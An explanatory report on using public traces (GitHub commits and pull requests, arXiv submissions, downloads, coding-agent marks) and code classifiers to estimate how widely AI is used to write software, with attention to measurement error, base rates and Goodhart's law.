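# Reading AI progress and diffusion from public traces: code, papers, job postings and downloads

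## What public traces are and what they could measure

Digital exhaust consists of records that people and computer systems leave behind as a by-product of doing something else. Examples include a bank's log of which cash machine a customer used and the history that builds up when programmers save their changes to a shared project. A trace is one kind of digital exhaust, such as download counts or job advertisements. Researchers and forecasters use several public traces as evidence about how good artificial intelligence (AI) systems are, how far their use has spread, and how many people can do research on making them act as intended.

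Surveys are the older method, and their problems push researchers towards traces. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) compare the two in *TED-On*, a framework for classifying errors in studies of online behaviour. Survey participation has been falling. Respondents forget, or give answers that make them look good, and researchers can survey people about an unforeseen event only after it has happened. Traces cost less, come in larger samples and record behaviour almost immediately. The people who leave them are usually unaware of the study, so researchers can see what they did instead of relying on what they report. But researchers have less control over the data, because they can't write the questions as they would in a survey and have to use whatever a platform happened to store.

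The companies that sell AI have the best records of its use, including how many accounts they have and how often each one is active. Outsiders see little of this and are left with public traces. Sen and colleagues note the same problem with online platforms in general, where the data often exist but the owners may withhold them to protect privacy or their commercial interests.

### The four main traces

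Code activity is the most detailed of these traces. Programmers keep a project in a repository, which stores the code and a history of every change, or commit. To add work to a project, a programmer usually opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before merging. GitHub, the largest site for hosting repositories, publishes regular totals. It logged 17.9 billion pushes (a push uploads one or more commits) and 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the twelve months to 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub also releases figures by economy every quarter, and few official statistics on technology use cover so many countries that often. Its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* reported that pushes and pull requests from developers in one economy to public repositories in another grew by 16% that quarter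 compared with the one before.

Preprints are papers that researchers post publicly before peer review. The server arXiv hosts much of the research on AI, and anyone can read its titles, abstracts, author names and dates. Boboris (2026) reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a notice on arXiv's blog, that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

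In job postings, employers describe the skills they are willing to pay for, and a researcher can collect the postings in bulk and count how many mention AI. Downloads are even simpler to measure because sites that distribute software packages and AI models count the downloads of each file, and many publish the counts.

### Three things people want to know

Capability is what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Diffusion is how widely and intensively people use AI, and who and where those people are. Alignment expertise is people's ability to do research on making AI systems act as intended. The three are easy to confuse because all of them may be growing at the same time, so readers can take almost any rising curve as evidence for whichever one they have in mind.

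AI capability and diffusion can change independently. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy. A released version is a fixed file, so what the model can do on its own stays the same, but its monthly downloads may still triple as more firms and hobbyists adopt it. That increase reflects diffusion and has no bearing on how many people can do alignment research. Capability can also rise without any change in downloads, as when a laboratory trains a much stronger system and keeps it in-house.

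The general problem is one of construct validity, social scientists' term for the degree to which a count measures what people take it to measure. *From traces to measures* (2024), on psychological measurement from text, compares a thermometer with a Twitter hashtag. The thermometer was designed to measure temperature, so its readings have a known meaning, but nobody designed the hashtag to measure anything. *Biased Bytes* (2022), a study of whether online traces can reveal what people eat, gives a higher-stakes example from the measurement of crime, where analysts often have only arrest records. Arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who breaks the law, so a map of arrests can reflect police habits and be mistaken for a map of crime.

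*Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people measure research software, distinguishes constructs, indicators and metrics. A construct is the abstract property of interest, an indicator is an observable signal that people believe is related to it, and a metric is a repeatable calculation that gives the indicator a value. The number of stars on a GitHub project (a star is roughly a public bookmark) is a good metric, but counting stars carefully can't establish whether they indicate the project's impact. The review's evidence suggests that they are closer to a sign of visibility. Downloads indicate access, and automated systems can account for most of them. Commits indicate activity rather than quality, and citations reflect recognition from other scholars but miss the value of keeping software working. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues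 chose the review's 49 references by following citations outward from works they already knew, so the review can show that such mismatches between metrics and constructs occur, but not how common they are.

Validity can be tested. If a count measures a construct, it should change along with other measures of that construct and stay the same when only a different construct changes. By this test, the download counter in the example above is a rough measure of diffusion but not a measure of capability at all.

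### From activity to count

Even with a well-chosen indicator, the number in a chart is several steps away from the activity behind it. Something happens, and part of it leaves a record. Part of the record is public. Part of what is public turns up in the researcher's search, along with some items that do not belong there. As a formula:

observed count = true activity × share recorded × share public × share detected + false detections

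The share recorded is the part of an activity that leaves a record identifying it as that activity. For example, a programmer who copies a function from a chatbot and commits it under their own name leaves a record of the commit but not of the AI use.

The public share of activity can be much smaller than it looks. It's FOSS, summarising GitHub's figures for 2025, reported that 63% of repositories on the site were public but that 81.5% of contributions went into private ones, so a count of public activity covers only 18.5% of contributions. A researcher who assumed that 63% of contributions were public, and scaled up accordingly, would estimate less than a third of the true total.

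Detection brings errors in both directions. Sen and colleagues take the case of someone who wants every search-engine query about the US president during Donald Trump's term and collects those that contain the word "Trump". The haul includes queries about Melania Trump and about playing a trump card, and it leaves out people who typed "the president". Two standard quantities describe this. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct. Recall is the share of true items that the search flags, which is the "share detected" in the formula. With both in hand, a researcher can work backwards:

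true activity = (observed count × precision) ÷ (share recorded × share public × share detected)

Once false detections are removed, the count is a lower bound on the true value, because none of the three shares can exceed one. Trends are more reliable than levels as long as the shares stay constant, though in practice researchers can rarely observe them. If a search always catches a tenth of the activity, it understates the level by a factor of ten, but a doubling in the count still means a doubling in the activity.

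A coding agent is an AI system that carries out whole programming tasks, running tools and editing files by itself. Suppose coding agents make 100,000 changes to software in some country in January and another 100,000 in June. A researcher looks for these changes by searching for an agent mark, in this case a line that names the agent as co-author. Only a fifth of the January changes carry the line. In April the maker of the most popular agent switches the line on by default, and two-fifths of the June changes carry it.

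| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| True agent changes | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share recorded (carries the line) | 20% | 40% |
| Share public | 50% | 50% |
| Share detected | 90% | 90% |
| False detections | 0 | 0 |
| Observed count | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| All public changes, by people and agents | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Observed agent share | 4.5% | 9% |

The count doubles in five months only because a default setting changed. Dividing by the total does not help, since the share doubles too. Agents made 50,000 of the 200,000 public changes in each month, or 25%, so the researcher has reported a level that is far too low and growth that did not occur.

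The last step, dividing by a denominator, changes what the number means. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's first draft, which EconoTimes put at roughly six times the number in March. Over the same months, the share of pull requests that began this way rose from 17% to a little over 40%, an increase of about two and a half times. The share rose less than the count because the total number of pull requests also grew by something like two and a half times. Neither figure measures how many people use agents, because one account can leave a thousand records and another just one.

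### How traces fail

Traces fail in four main ways: records go missing, recording rules change, people inflate the counts on purpose, and AI systems produce the activity themselves.

The simplest problem is missing records. An engineer who uses an AI model all day in a company's private repository adds nothing to any public count. A rule change makes counts from before and after it hard to compare, as the new default did in the invented example. A real rule change took effect on 1 October 2026, when arXiv updated its limit on how fast any author may submit papers. The server still received 42,000 new papers that month, more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The number it would have received under the old rule is unknown, so the growth from September to October is no longer a clean measure of how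 much authors are writing. People with a motive can also inflate counts deliberately, as when the owner of a software project buys stars from fake accounts. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues list stars, downloads and the pace of commits among the metrics that people can manipulate.

AI-made activity is a different problem, and a newer one at this scale. When an agent opens a pull request, the record is genuine and public, and a search may well detect it correctly, so every term in the formula can be accurate. But the link between the activity and the construct has changed. The number of commits was a rough indicator of human effort when each commit took somebody time, and it stops being one when software can produce commits by the million. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual review, announced record numbers of commits and pushes as developers build with agents. According to Tom's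 Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*, monthly commits on GitHub rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, a larger increase than any plausible rise in programmers' effort.

The same thing has happened to papers. Boboris explained that there used to be a practical limit to how many independent papers a person could write, and arXiv's volunteer moderators could restrict the few authors who far exceeded it. With AI tools, that limit is "now up for debate".

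The damage to the counts is less certain than the volumes suggest. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues call AI's inflation of commit and download counts "anticipated", meaning that they project it from known weaknesses and no one has yet measured its size. They do cite evidence from Meta for a related effect. The number of code changes per developer there rose by half in a year and the amount of code in each change more than doubled, with AI agents responsible for most of the growth. Code per developer therefore more than tripled, and human reviewers fell so far behind that the company began to approve low-risk changes automatically. Such a surge distorts commit counts as a measure of how hard people are working, but it is useful to someone studying the diffusion of AI if they can tell the agents' commits apart from the rest.

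### Goodhart's law

Deliberate inflation of a measure is an example of Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the definition of money supply that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with price inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in a bibliography of its conference volumes, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to what became Goodhart's law. The wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the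 anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997).

In *Goodhart's law* (posted online in 2018), Goodhart called the idea a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. He wrote that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 could have upset any monetary relationship, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. Some of that would probably have happened even if the measures had not become targets. When officials pick the measure with the best record out of several, some of that record is luck, which does not last. Researchers run the same risk when they select a trace because it closely matched past data, as Google did when it chose the search terms that Google Flu Trends used to estimate influenza.

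Incentives make up the rest of the mechanism. People who know that a number will affect them adjust their behaviour to move it. Goodhart added that the authorities who set a target may overlook manipulation because they like to show that they have met it. Digital exhaust has some protection at first, because the people who leave it are not trying to hit a target. It loses this protection once investors start to look at stars, or universities at paper counts. Activity by AI systems can raise the numbers without any such incentive. A programmer who hands a task to an agent wants the task done, and the commit count goes up whether or not anyone is watching it.

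## Estimating how much code AI writes from the code itself

AI models write code in characteristic styles, so their code may be recognisable even when a commit has no record of AI use. A researcher can train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to recognise those styles and then run it on millions of commits. Unlike counting agent marks, this method doesn't depend on anyone disclosing that they used AI. But the classifier can be wrong about any given commit, so the researcher also has to estimate its error rate.

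In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to estimate how much new Python code AI wrote in six countries. They collected the public Python commits of 100,097 GitHub users in the United States. For China, France, Germany, India and Russia, they drew a random sample of 2,000 developers per country for each year from 2019 to 2024. They extracted 5 million functions, self-contained blocks of code that each do one job, from about 31 million commits. According to the study's preprint, they kept a function only if the commit had changed more than 80% of its lines, so a small repair to old code did not count as a new function.

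### Training the classifier

A classifier learns from examples with known answers. For examples of human-written code, Daniotti and colleagues took functions from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. Programming style changes over time, so they added later functions from the HumanEval datasets, collections of programming problems used to test code-writing models. The human set contained 4,000 functions, according to the preprint.

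The researchers generated the AI examples in two steps. One language model read a human function and described in English what it did, its inputs and its output. A second model saw only the description and wrote a function to match. For a function that removes repeated addresses from a mailing list, the first model might write "takes a list of e-mail addresses and returns it without duplicates", and the second would write its own code for that job. Each human function therefore has an AI counterpart with the same purpose, so the classifier can't succeed by learning that people and AI systems work on different kinds of problem. Working from a description also stops the second model from copying the original's layout and variable names.

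The classifier uses GraphCodeBERT, an existing model trained on large amounts of code. It converts each function into a list of numbers that reflects its words and symbols, its comments and how values pass between its variables. A final layer turns those numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. The team trained the classifier on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest.

On the test examples, the classifier reached a ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.964. This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen AI function a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so it ranks about 96 in 100 such pairs correctly. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1.

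That score comes from clean examples, and real code is messier because programmers edit what a model gives them. According to the preprint, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini wrote the AI examples, and the classifier may do worse on code from other companies' models. Shihab and co-authors (2024) point out that developers typically tune a detector to particular models without systematically checking it on others. *AICD Bench* (2026), a set of harder tests for code detectors, adds that most studies build their own dataset, often with only a few programming languages.

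Daniotti and colleagues checked some of this by running the classifier on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots. They report that it still worked, with somewhat lower accuracy. The study's replication archive, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), lists Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3 among the newer models. So 0.964 is best read as the score under favourable conditions.

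### The estimates for 2024

By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, up from about 5% in 2022. The share was 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China, according to *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna research institute that led the work. Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 27%. The estimates showed no difference in AI use between men and women.

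The study also compared each American developer's output across quarters to test whether they produced more when they used more AI, adjusting for changes over time that affected everyone. Going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. Senior developers accounted for all of the gain, with 6.2% more commits, and early-career developers showed no statistically significant change. The comparison rules out fixed differences between people, such as talent, but not everything that changes for one person from quarter to quarter. A developer who starts a new project may both commit more and use AI more, without one causing the other.

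The first preprint put the American share at 30.1% and the effect on output at 2.4%. The published paper revised these to 29% and 3.6%. The sample also changed, from 170,000 developers in one draft to 160,097 in the published paper. The share changed little, but the output effect grew by half, which suggests that it is much more sensitive to choices about sample and method.

The data behind all of these figures stop in December 2024, five months before GitHub opened its own coding agent to the public. Most AI code in the sample would have come from chatbots and autocompletion tools, and the study can't show what share of code AI writes in late 2026.

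### Correcting for the classifier's errors

The share of functions that a classifier flags is not the share that AI wrote. Some flagged functions are human, and some AI functions escape. Two rates describe these errors. The true positive rate is the share of AI functions that the classifier flags, which is the same thing as recall. The false positive rate is the share of human functions that it flags by mistake. Flagged functions come from both groups, so:

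flagged share = true positive rate × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In a hypothetical case, a classifier flags 34% of functions and has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. AI's true share of the functions is then (34 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 30%. Out of 1,000 functions, the classifier would correctly flag 270 of the 300 that AI wrote and wrongly flag 70 of the 700 that people wrote, for a total of 340, or 34%.

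Suppose people's code comes to look more like AI's, perhaps because programmers pick up habits from the tools they use, and the false positive rate rises to 15%. With the same 34% flagged, the true share is (34 − 15) ÷ (90 − 15), or about 25%. A researcher who still used the old rate would report 30%. Errors in the true positive rate change the estimate less here, because AI wrote only a minority of the functions and the false positive rate applies to all the others.

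The researchers correct their figures in this way. They derive the same formula in the preprint's supplement and apply it throughout, and the replication archive describes its country estimates as having "corrected shares". But the two error rates come from examples the researchers constructed, so the correction is right only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates on real code from 2024, in every country, as it does on functions from 2018 and AI-written versions of them.

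### Coding agents and the base-rate problem

A later study, *Agent or Human?* (2026), gives reason to doubt that error rates stay the same. Horikawa, Li and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established public repositories and tested whether a detector could recognise the work of five coding agents (Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules) after they had removed every agent mark. They used the removed marks as labels for training and testing, and tested the detector on repositories that were not in its training data.

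The best detectors reached an AUC of 0.859, relying mainly on commit messages and less on the code. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, against 10 for a human message in the same repositories. A word-based detector given only the code changes scored 0.716. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same repository, programming language and month, that detector's score for Claude Code fell to 0.533, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

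This is far below the 0.964 that Daniotti and colleagues report, but the two scores come from different tasks. Horikawa and colleagues worked with real changes in many programming languages, where one commit can mix human and AI lines, instead of complete Python functions that a model had written from scratch. They also tried CodeBERT, an older relative of GraphCodeBERT, which scored only 0.589 on code changes alone. They did not retrain its internal parameters, so a version tuned for the task might have done better.

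Agents made 5.9% of the commits in the main test. At that share, the best detector had a recall of 0.497 and a precision of 0.332, so about two of every three commits it flagged were labeled human. An AUC of 0.859 is compatible with this low precision because AUC measures how often a detector scores a random agent commit above a random human one, regardless of how common each is. Human commits outnumbered agent commits by 16 to 1 in the repositories, so even a small error rate on human commits produces many false alarms, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

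The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 6.3%. In 1,000 commits there are 59 by agents, and the detector catches 29 of them. It also flags 6.3% of the 941 human commits, which is another 59. If both error rates stayed the same and only the agents' share rose, precision would improve a great deal:

| Agents' true share | Agent commits flagged, per 1,000 | Human commits flagged, per 1,000 | Precision | Total flagged |
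|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 29 | 59 | 33% | 8.8% |
| 29% | 144 | 45 | 76% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 249 | 31 | 89% | 28.0% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, so a precision figure means little without the share of AI work in the test sample. Testing on equal numbers of human and AI examples makes a detector look far more useful than it will be where AI work is rare.

Some of the detector's apparent false alarms may be correct. Horikawa and colleagues labelled a commit human if it carried no recognised sign of AI, but developers can switch those signs off, which is why they treat counts of marked agent commits as a lower bound. Any unmarked agent commit that the detector found would have counted as an error, making the measured precision too low, though other labelling mistakes could have made it too high.

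### When an overall share survives bad verdicts

A detector with 33% precision is useless for accusing anyone of using an agent, but it could still support an estimate of the overall share of commits made with agents. In the table's first row, it flags 8.8% of commits. Correcting for a true positive rate of 49.7% and a false positive rate of 6.3% gives 5.9%, which is the true share. This correction requires an estimate of how many flags are wrong, but not which ones. Word-frequency estimates of AI use in scientific papers rely on the same principle.

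Random errors tend to cancel out over millions of functions, but much less for one person. Daniotti and colleagues estimated each developer's AI use by averaging over just eight functions at a time, according to the preprint. Such noisy estimates tend to hide part of any real effect, and the estimated effect on output grew when the researchers averaged over more functions. They therefore regard 3.6% as probably too low. However, averaging does not rule out a common cause for busy quarters and AI use.

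More data does not remove an error in the rates. Suppose the false positive rate of the commit detector rose from 6.3% to 8% and nobody noticed. The corrected share would come out at 9.6% instead of 5.9%, so agent use would appear to have grown by more than half when it had not changed. Such errors matter more for weak detectors because the correction divides by the gap between the true and false positive rates, and a small gap magnifies every mistake.

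Horikawa and colleagues found signs of this kind of drift. They compared commits without AI marks from 2020–21, 2023–24 and 2025–26, mostly from the same repositories. Commit messages grew longer, and in the last period the median commit grew from 16 changed lines to 21. A detector's AUC rose from 0.792 to 0.841 when they trained it with human commits from 2023–24 instead of current ones. An outdated human sample makes human and AI commits look easier to separate than they are, which is a concern for a classifier whose human examples come largely from 2018.

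The drift may have occurred because people now write code differently, in which case an old classifier flags too many human commits. Or the commits labelled "human" may contain more and more unmarked AI work, in which case the classifier would be right to flag them. Recent code known to be written by humans would settle the question, but it is hard to find now that so many programmers have AI tools. Daniotti and colleagues' later HumanEval functions help a little, though short solutions to set problems are not much like ordinary project code.

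New tools create a worse problem, because detectors can fail on agents they weren't trained on. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data and then tested on it, the word-based detector's AUC fell to 0.524. A second detector, which used measurements such as message length, kept an AUC of 0.702. But at the cut-off score chosen on the other agents, it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, and its precision implies that it flagged about 0.4% of human ones. The correction divides by the difference between these two rates, which is nearly zero, so the flagged share contains practically no information about how much people use Claude Code.

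Performance also fell and recovered for a detector that the researchers trained on commits from June 2025 and never updated. Its AUC for Copilot was 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August. During the dip, fewer of Copilot's messages contained the standard line "Initial plan". Someone using such a detector could have mistaken this change in wording for a fall and recovery in Copilot's popularity.

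### How far to trust the country ranking

Daniotti and colleagues' ranking of countries could be wrong if the classifier makes different errors in different countries or if public Python code represents some countries better than others.

False positives alone can't easily explain the widest gaps. The correction above used invented rates of 90% for true positives and 10% for false positives. For a country with a true share of 23% to appear at 29% after that correction, its real false positive rate would have to be about 16%. For a country with a true share of 12%, it would have to be about 25%. This kind of error could therefore explain the American lead over Germany much more easily than the lead over China. The one-point difference between France and Germany is too small to interpret.

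Missed AI code is a more serious concern for China. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic block access there, so Chinese developers have more reason to use domestic models, while the classifier was trained on code from OpenAI's models. If AI writes 20% of functions in two countries and the classifier catches 90% of them in one but 60% in the other, with a 10% false positive rate in both, correcting both with the 90% rate gives estimates of 20% and 12.5%. Language could also cause the classifier to miss AI code. Its AI examples were generated from English descriptions, and it uses comments as input, so it might be more likely to classify a function with Chinese or Russian comments as human-written. The successful check on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, makes a large failure less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

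The study leaves out code on Gitee, a domestic alternative to GitHub that Chinese programmers also use, and Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort the Chinese estimate. The direction of the distortion is uncertain. Chinese developers on GitHub may be more international than other Chinese programmers and better able to reach American models through private networks, which would make the 12% estimate too high for the country as a whole. It could instead be too low if Gitee's users rely heavily on domestic models.

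Python makes up only about 17% of code on GitHub, by the study's figure, and AI use may differ in other languages. A country whose programmers write mostly Java or C could have a different overall share of AI-written code than its Python suggests. Researchers can't simply run the same classifier on other languages. *Can we tell when AI wrote that code?*, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes detectors trained on one language that transferred fairly well between similar languages, such as C++ and Java, but less well to Python or JavaScript.

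The data for every country leave out private repositories, which receive most contributions on GitHub. Daniotti and colleagues note that their American figure is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have claimed for their own programmers. This gives some support to the American estimate, although companies choose their own definitions of AI-written code and have an interest in reporting a high number. The researchers offer no similar comparison for the other five countries, where the mix of public and private work may be quite different. The evidence supports a large American lead over China in AI use in public Python code on GitHub at the end of 2024, but it is much weaker evidence for ranking countries by how much their programmers used AI overall.

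## Counting the marks that coding agents leave on GitHub

Many coding agents leave an explicit mark when they change a repository. Researchers can search for these marks without judging from the code's style who wrote it. These searches miss unmarked agent work, which looks just like human work in the records. Chatbots and autocompletion tools seldom leave marks, so the counts measure the diffusion of coding agents but miss most other AI help with programming.

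### Kinds of mark, and how they disappear

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) sorts the marks into four types. Some agents have a bot account, whose name and e-mail address appear in the commit's author field. Others add a signature to the commit message, such as "Generated by Replit" or a co-author line that names Claude. Aider, an open-source agent, adds "(aider)" after the developer's name. The fourth type is a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md, which contains a project's instructions for Anthropic's agent Claude Code.

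A configuration file is weaker evidence than the other three. It suggests that someone set up an agent for the project but doesn't link the agent to any particular change. It may not even identify the agent. OpenAI's Codex introduced AGENTS.md, for example, but dozens of other agents now read it.

Coding agents can also leave marks on pull requests. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searches for labels such as "codex" and for branches (separate lines of work within a repository) whose names begin with "copilot/". Its full list has 196 search rules for 63 agents.

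Robbes and colleagues report that users can turn off all the marks that agents leave in commits. Claude Code has a setting for this, and Codex users can change the default prefix of its branch names. Developers can also keep a configuration file out of the repository by naming it in .gitignore, a list of files for the version-control program Git to skip. That list is part of the repository, so Robbes and colleagues search it too.

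Marks can also disappear without anyone trying to hide them. Some projects "squash" each pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can remove the agent's name. Amplifying's *Methodology*, the guide to a public index of coding agents, lists 13 of 35 agents as leaving no detectable public sign at all, including the code editor Windsurf.

Cursor, another code editor with a built-in agent, is a real example of a changed default looking like a surge in use. It marked almost no commits before February 2026, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). The company then began marking its agent's commits, and about a million commits a month carried the mark that spring. But Khosravani and Mockus had found Cursor's configuration file in 28,909 projects as early as December 2024, so the jump is a poor guide to when developers started using it.

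### A census of 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus searched World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories from GitHub and other hosts. In its October 2025 snapshot, they found 28,154 Claude Code commits by searching for the tool's bot account. Searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, so the bot account search had found only 3.3% of the combined total. The share of all Claude Code commits that it found is unknown, because nobody knows how many carried no mark.

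The gap comes more from searching for the wrong mark than from searching for only one. The two searches overlapped on 21,971 commits, which implies that searching messages alone would have found about 99% of the total. But the right mark differs by agent. In December 2024, only four projects had an Aider configuration file, while the name suffix led to 355 developers and 25,215 commits. The opposite was true of GitHub Copilot, whose instruction file appeared in 92,276 projects, while fewer than 0.5% of commits carried its mark.

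Small changes to a search pattern can also change the count a great deal. When Khosravani and Mockus searched the October 2025 snapshot for the phrase "Generated by Replit", they found four commits from Replit, an online service where people build software with an agent. After they added another standard line that Replit puts in its commit messages, they found 312,705.

Khosravani and Mockus also checked 495 detections by hand. Every bot-account match was correct. Matches based on message signatures were correct 75% of the time in the October 2025 snapshot and 90.5% of the time in the April 2026 one, and some apparent matches for Claude were people named Claude. They describe their total for Claude Code as a lower bound, but it includes false detections. The 75% figure comes from only 80 commits by several agents, so it is too crude to correct the Claude Code total.

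Configuration files are easy to overcount. The April 2026 snapshot contained 888,177 occurrences of Claude's configuration files, but these came from only 21,078 projects, because one project can have many files and every edit creates a new version. In 63.6% of the projects, at least one commit also carried a Claude mark. Developers on the other projects may have set up the agent and never used it, or used it with the marks turned off.

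### Commits and pull requests show different agents

Khosravani and Mockus compared their commits with AIDev, a separate dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Marked commits, October 2025 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
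| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex dominates the pull request counts but almost disappears from the commit counts. The few extra months that the commit counts cover can't explain the difference. Codex ran on OpenAI's servers and submitted its work as pull requests, and squashing then removed its name from the commits. Claude Code usually committed directly. Of the 84,704 repositories where Codex had opened a pull request, the commit search found Codex in 37. A search of pull requests missed 79% of the repositories that had Claude Code commits.

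Pull requests and commits also give different pictures of what agents do. Devin, an agent from Cognition, appears often in both. Among its pull requests with a recognisable task type, 45% added features and 27% fixed bugs, compared with 21% and 46% of its commits. The samples come from different repositories, so differences between the projects may explain part of the gap. Even so, a researcher with only one of the samples could easily mistake it for a general description of Devin's work.

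This division between agents dates from 2025 and has already changed. By late November 2026, Amplifying estimated that 1.9 million public pull requests a week carried a Claude Code mark. A pull-request count that excludes Claude Code, on the assumption that it mostly commits directly, would now miss the largest agent in the data.

### Counting projects

Robbes and colleagues estimated what share of GitHub projects had used a coding agent. On 21 February 2026, they analysed 128,018 repositories that had at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, had been active in the previous three months, and were not copies of other projects. They found an agent's configuration file in 12.08% of them. Another 10.12% had no such file but had marks of an agent in their commits or pull requests, which brought the total to 22.20%. The researchers' high estimate was 28.66%. When they updated the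 study at the end of May, the range had risen to between 31.63% and 38.23%.

False detections are too rare to account for much of this. The researchers checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand, and found clear errors in about 2% of the commits, one pull request and none of the files. A few more cases were borderline, mostly involving tools that review code or make small fixes.

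Adoption was higher in younger projects, but otherwise large and mature projects had taken up agents at about the same rate as smaller ones. The February sample probably misses some of the heaviest users because it excludes projects created after August 2025, when the researchers drew up their list.

One mark is enough to make a project an adopter, so the share of projects can be far higher than the share of commits. If each commit has a probability *p* of carrying a mark, independently of the others, then a project with *n* commits has at least one mark with probability

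1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, this comes to 63%. In practice, marks cluster in certain projects, so the true gap is smaller. But a project that accepted a single bug fix from an agent in 2025 still counts the same as one where agents do most of the work.

### Fifteen projects or 5,682

Two counts of commits from the first half of 2026 show how much the measured share of AI commits depends on the choice of repositories. *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, reported that less than 1% of about 24,000 commits in fifteen widely used projects were demonstrably by AI. RedMonk counted a commit as AI-written if its author was a known agent or a co-author line named an AI tool.

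A wider scan of the same six months gave 4.13%. It covered 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. It also counted tool-specific attribution formats and "Assisted-By" lines that name an AI tool.

RedMonk had chosen five small, five medium and five large projects by number of contributors. It favoured projects written in C, because many of the most important small ones use that language, and it acknowledges this as a bias. The wider set takes in many smaller and newer repositories, and more that companies run. Applying both sets of marks to both samples separates the effect of the marks from the effect of the repositories:

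| Repositories | Commits, without merges | RedMonk's two marks | All four marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's fifteen | 17,323 | 94 (0.54%) | 182 (1.05%) |
| 5,682 critical repositories | 308,354 | 11,002 (3.57%) | 12,720 (4.13%) |

The extra marks add about half a percentage point in either sample. Moving to the larger sample adds about three points, so the choice of repositories explains most of the difference.

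The extra marks make a bigger difference in relative terms, nearly doubling the count in RedMonk's projects. They can change the count for a single repository far more. In go-git, a software library for working with Git, 12 of 731 commits carry one of RedMonk's two marks and 269 carry at least one of the four.

The share of marked commits depends slightly on which commits are counted. The table leaves out merge commits, which join two lines of work. With merges included, the fifteen projects have 23,346 commits and the same 94 marked ones, so the share falls from 0.54% to 0.40%.

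Small samples are risky here because agent use is uneven. Two of RedMonk's fifteen projects, ESP-IDF and OpenSSL, supplied 71 of the 94 marked commits, and almost half of the projects had none. In the larger set, ten repositories supplied 41% of the marked commits over the year to late July 2026, and only 19% of active repositories had any. Adding or removing one heavy user among the fifteen projects could change RedMonk's result several-fold.

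In the larger set, the marked share of commits rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Nearly all of the growth came from lines declaring an AI tool's help, while the share of commits with an agent as the author went from 0.40% to 0.41%. RedMonk cautions that such growth may come partly from tools starting to add co-author lines automatically, and that its own data can't separate this from wider use. In the larger set, the rise in February and March 2026 came mainly from Claude Code's lines, while Cursor's and Copilot's barely increased. If developers had generally become more willing to disclose AI use, all three would probably have risen.

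### One company's effect on a whole registry

A single organisation can dominate even a large sample. Over the year to late July 2026, 6.84% of commits in the critical repositories of NuGet, the package registry for Microsoft's .NET software platform, carried a mark. That was the highest rate among the nine registries with at least 30,000 commits, but it does not by itself show that .NET programmers had taken up agents faster than others.

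Repositories belonging to Microsoft and its .NET and Azure projects supplied 2,716 of NuGet's 2,842 marked commits, or 95.6%. Almost all of these had an autonomous agent as the author. About 10% of commits in these repositories carried a mark. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so it has unusual reasons to use agents in its own code. Excluding these repositories, NuGet's rate falls to 126 marked commits out of 14,283, or 0.88%.

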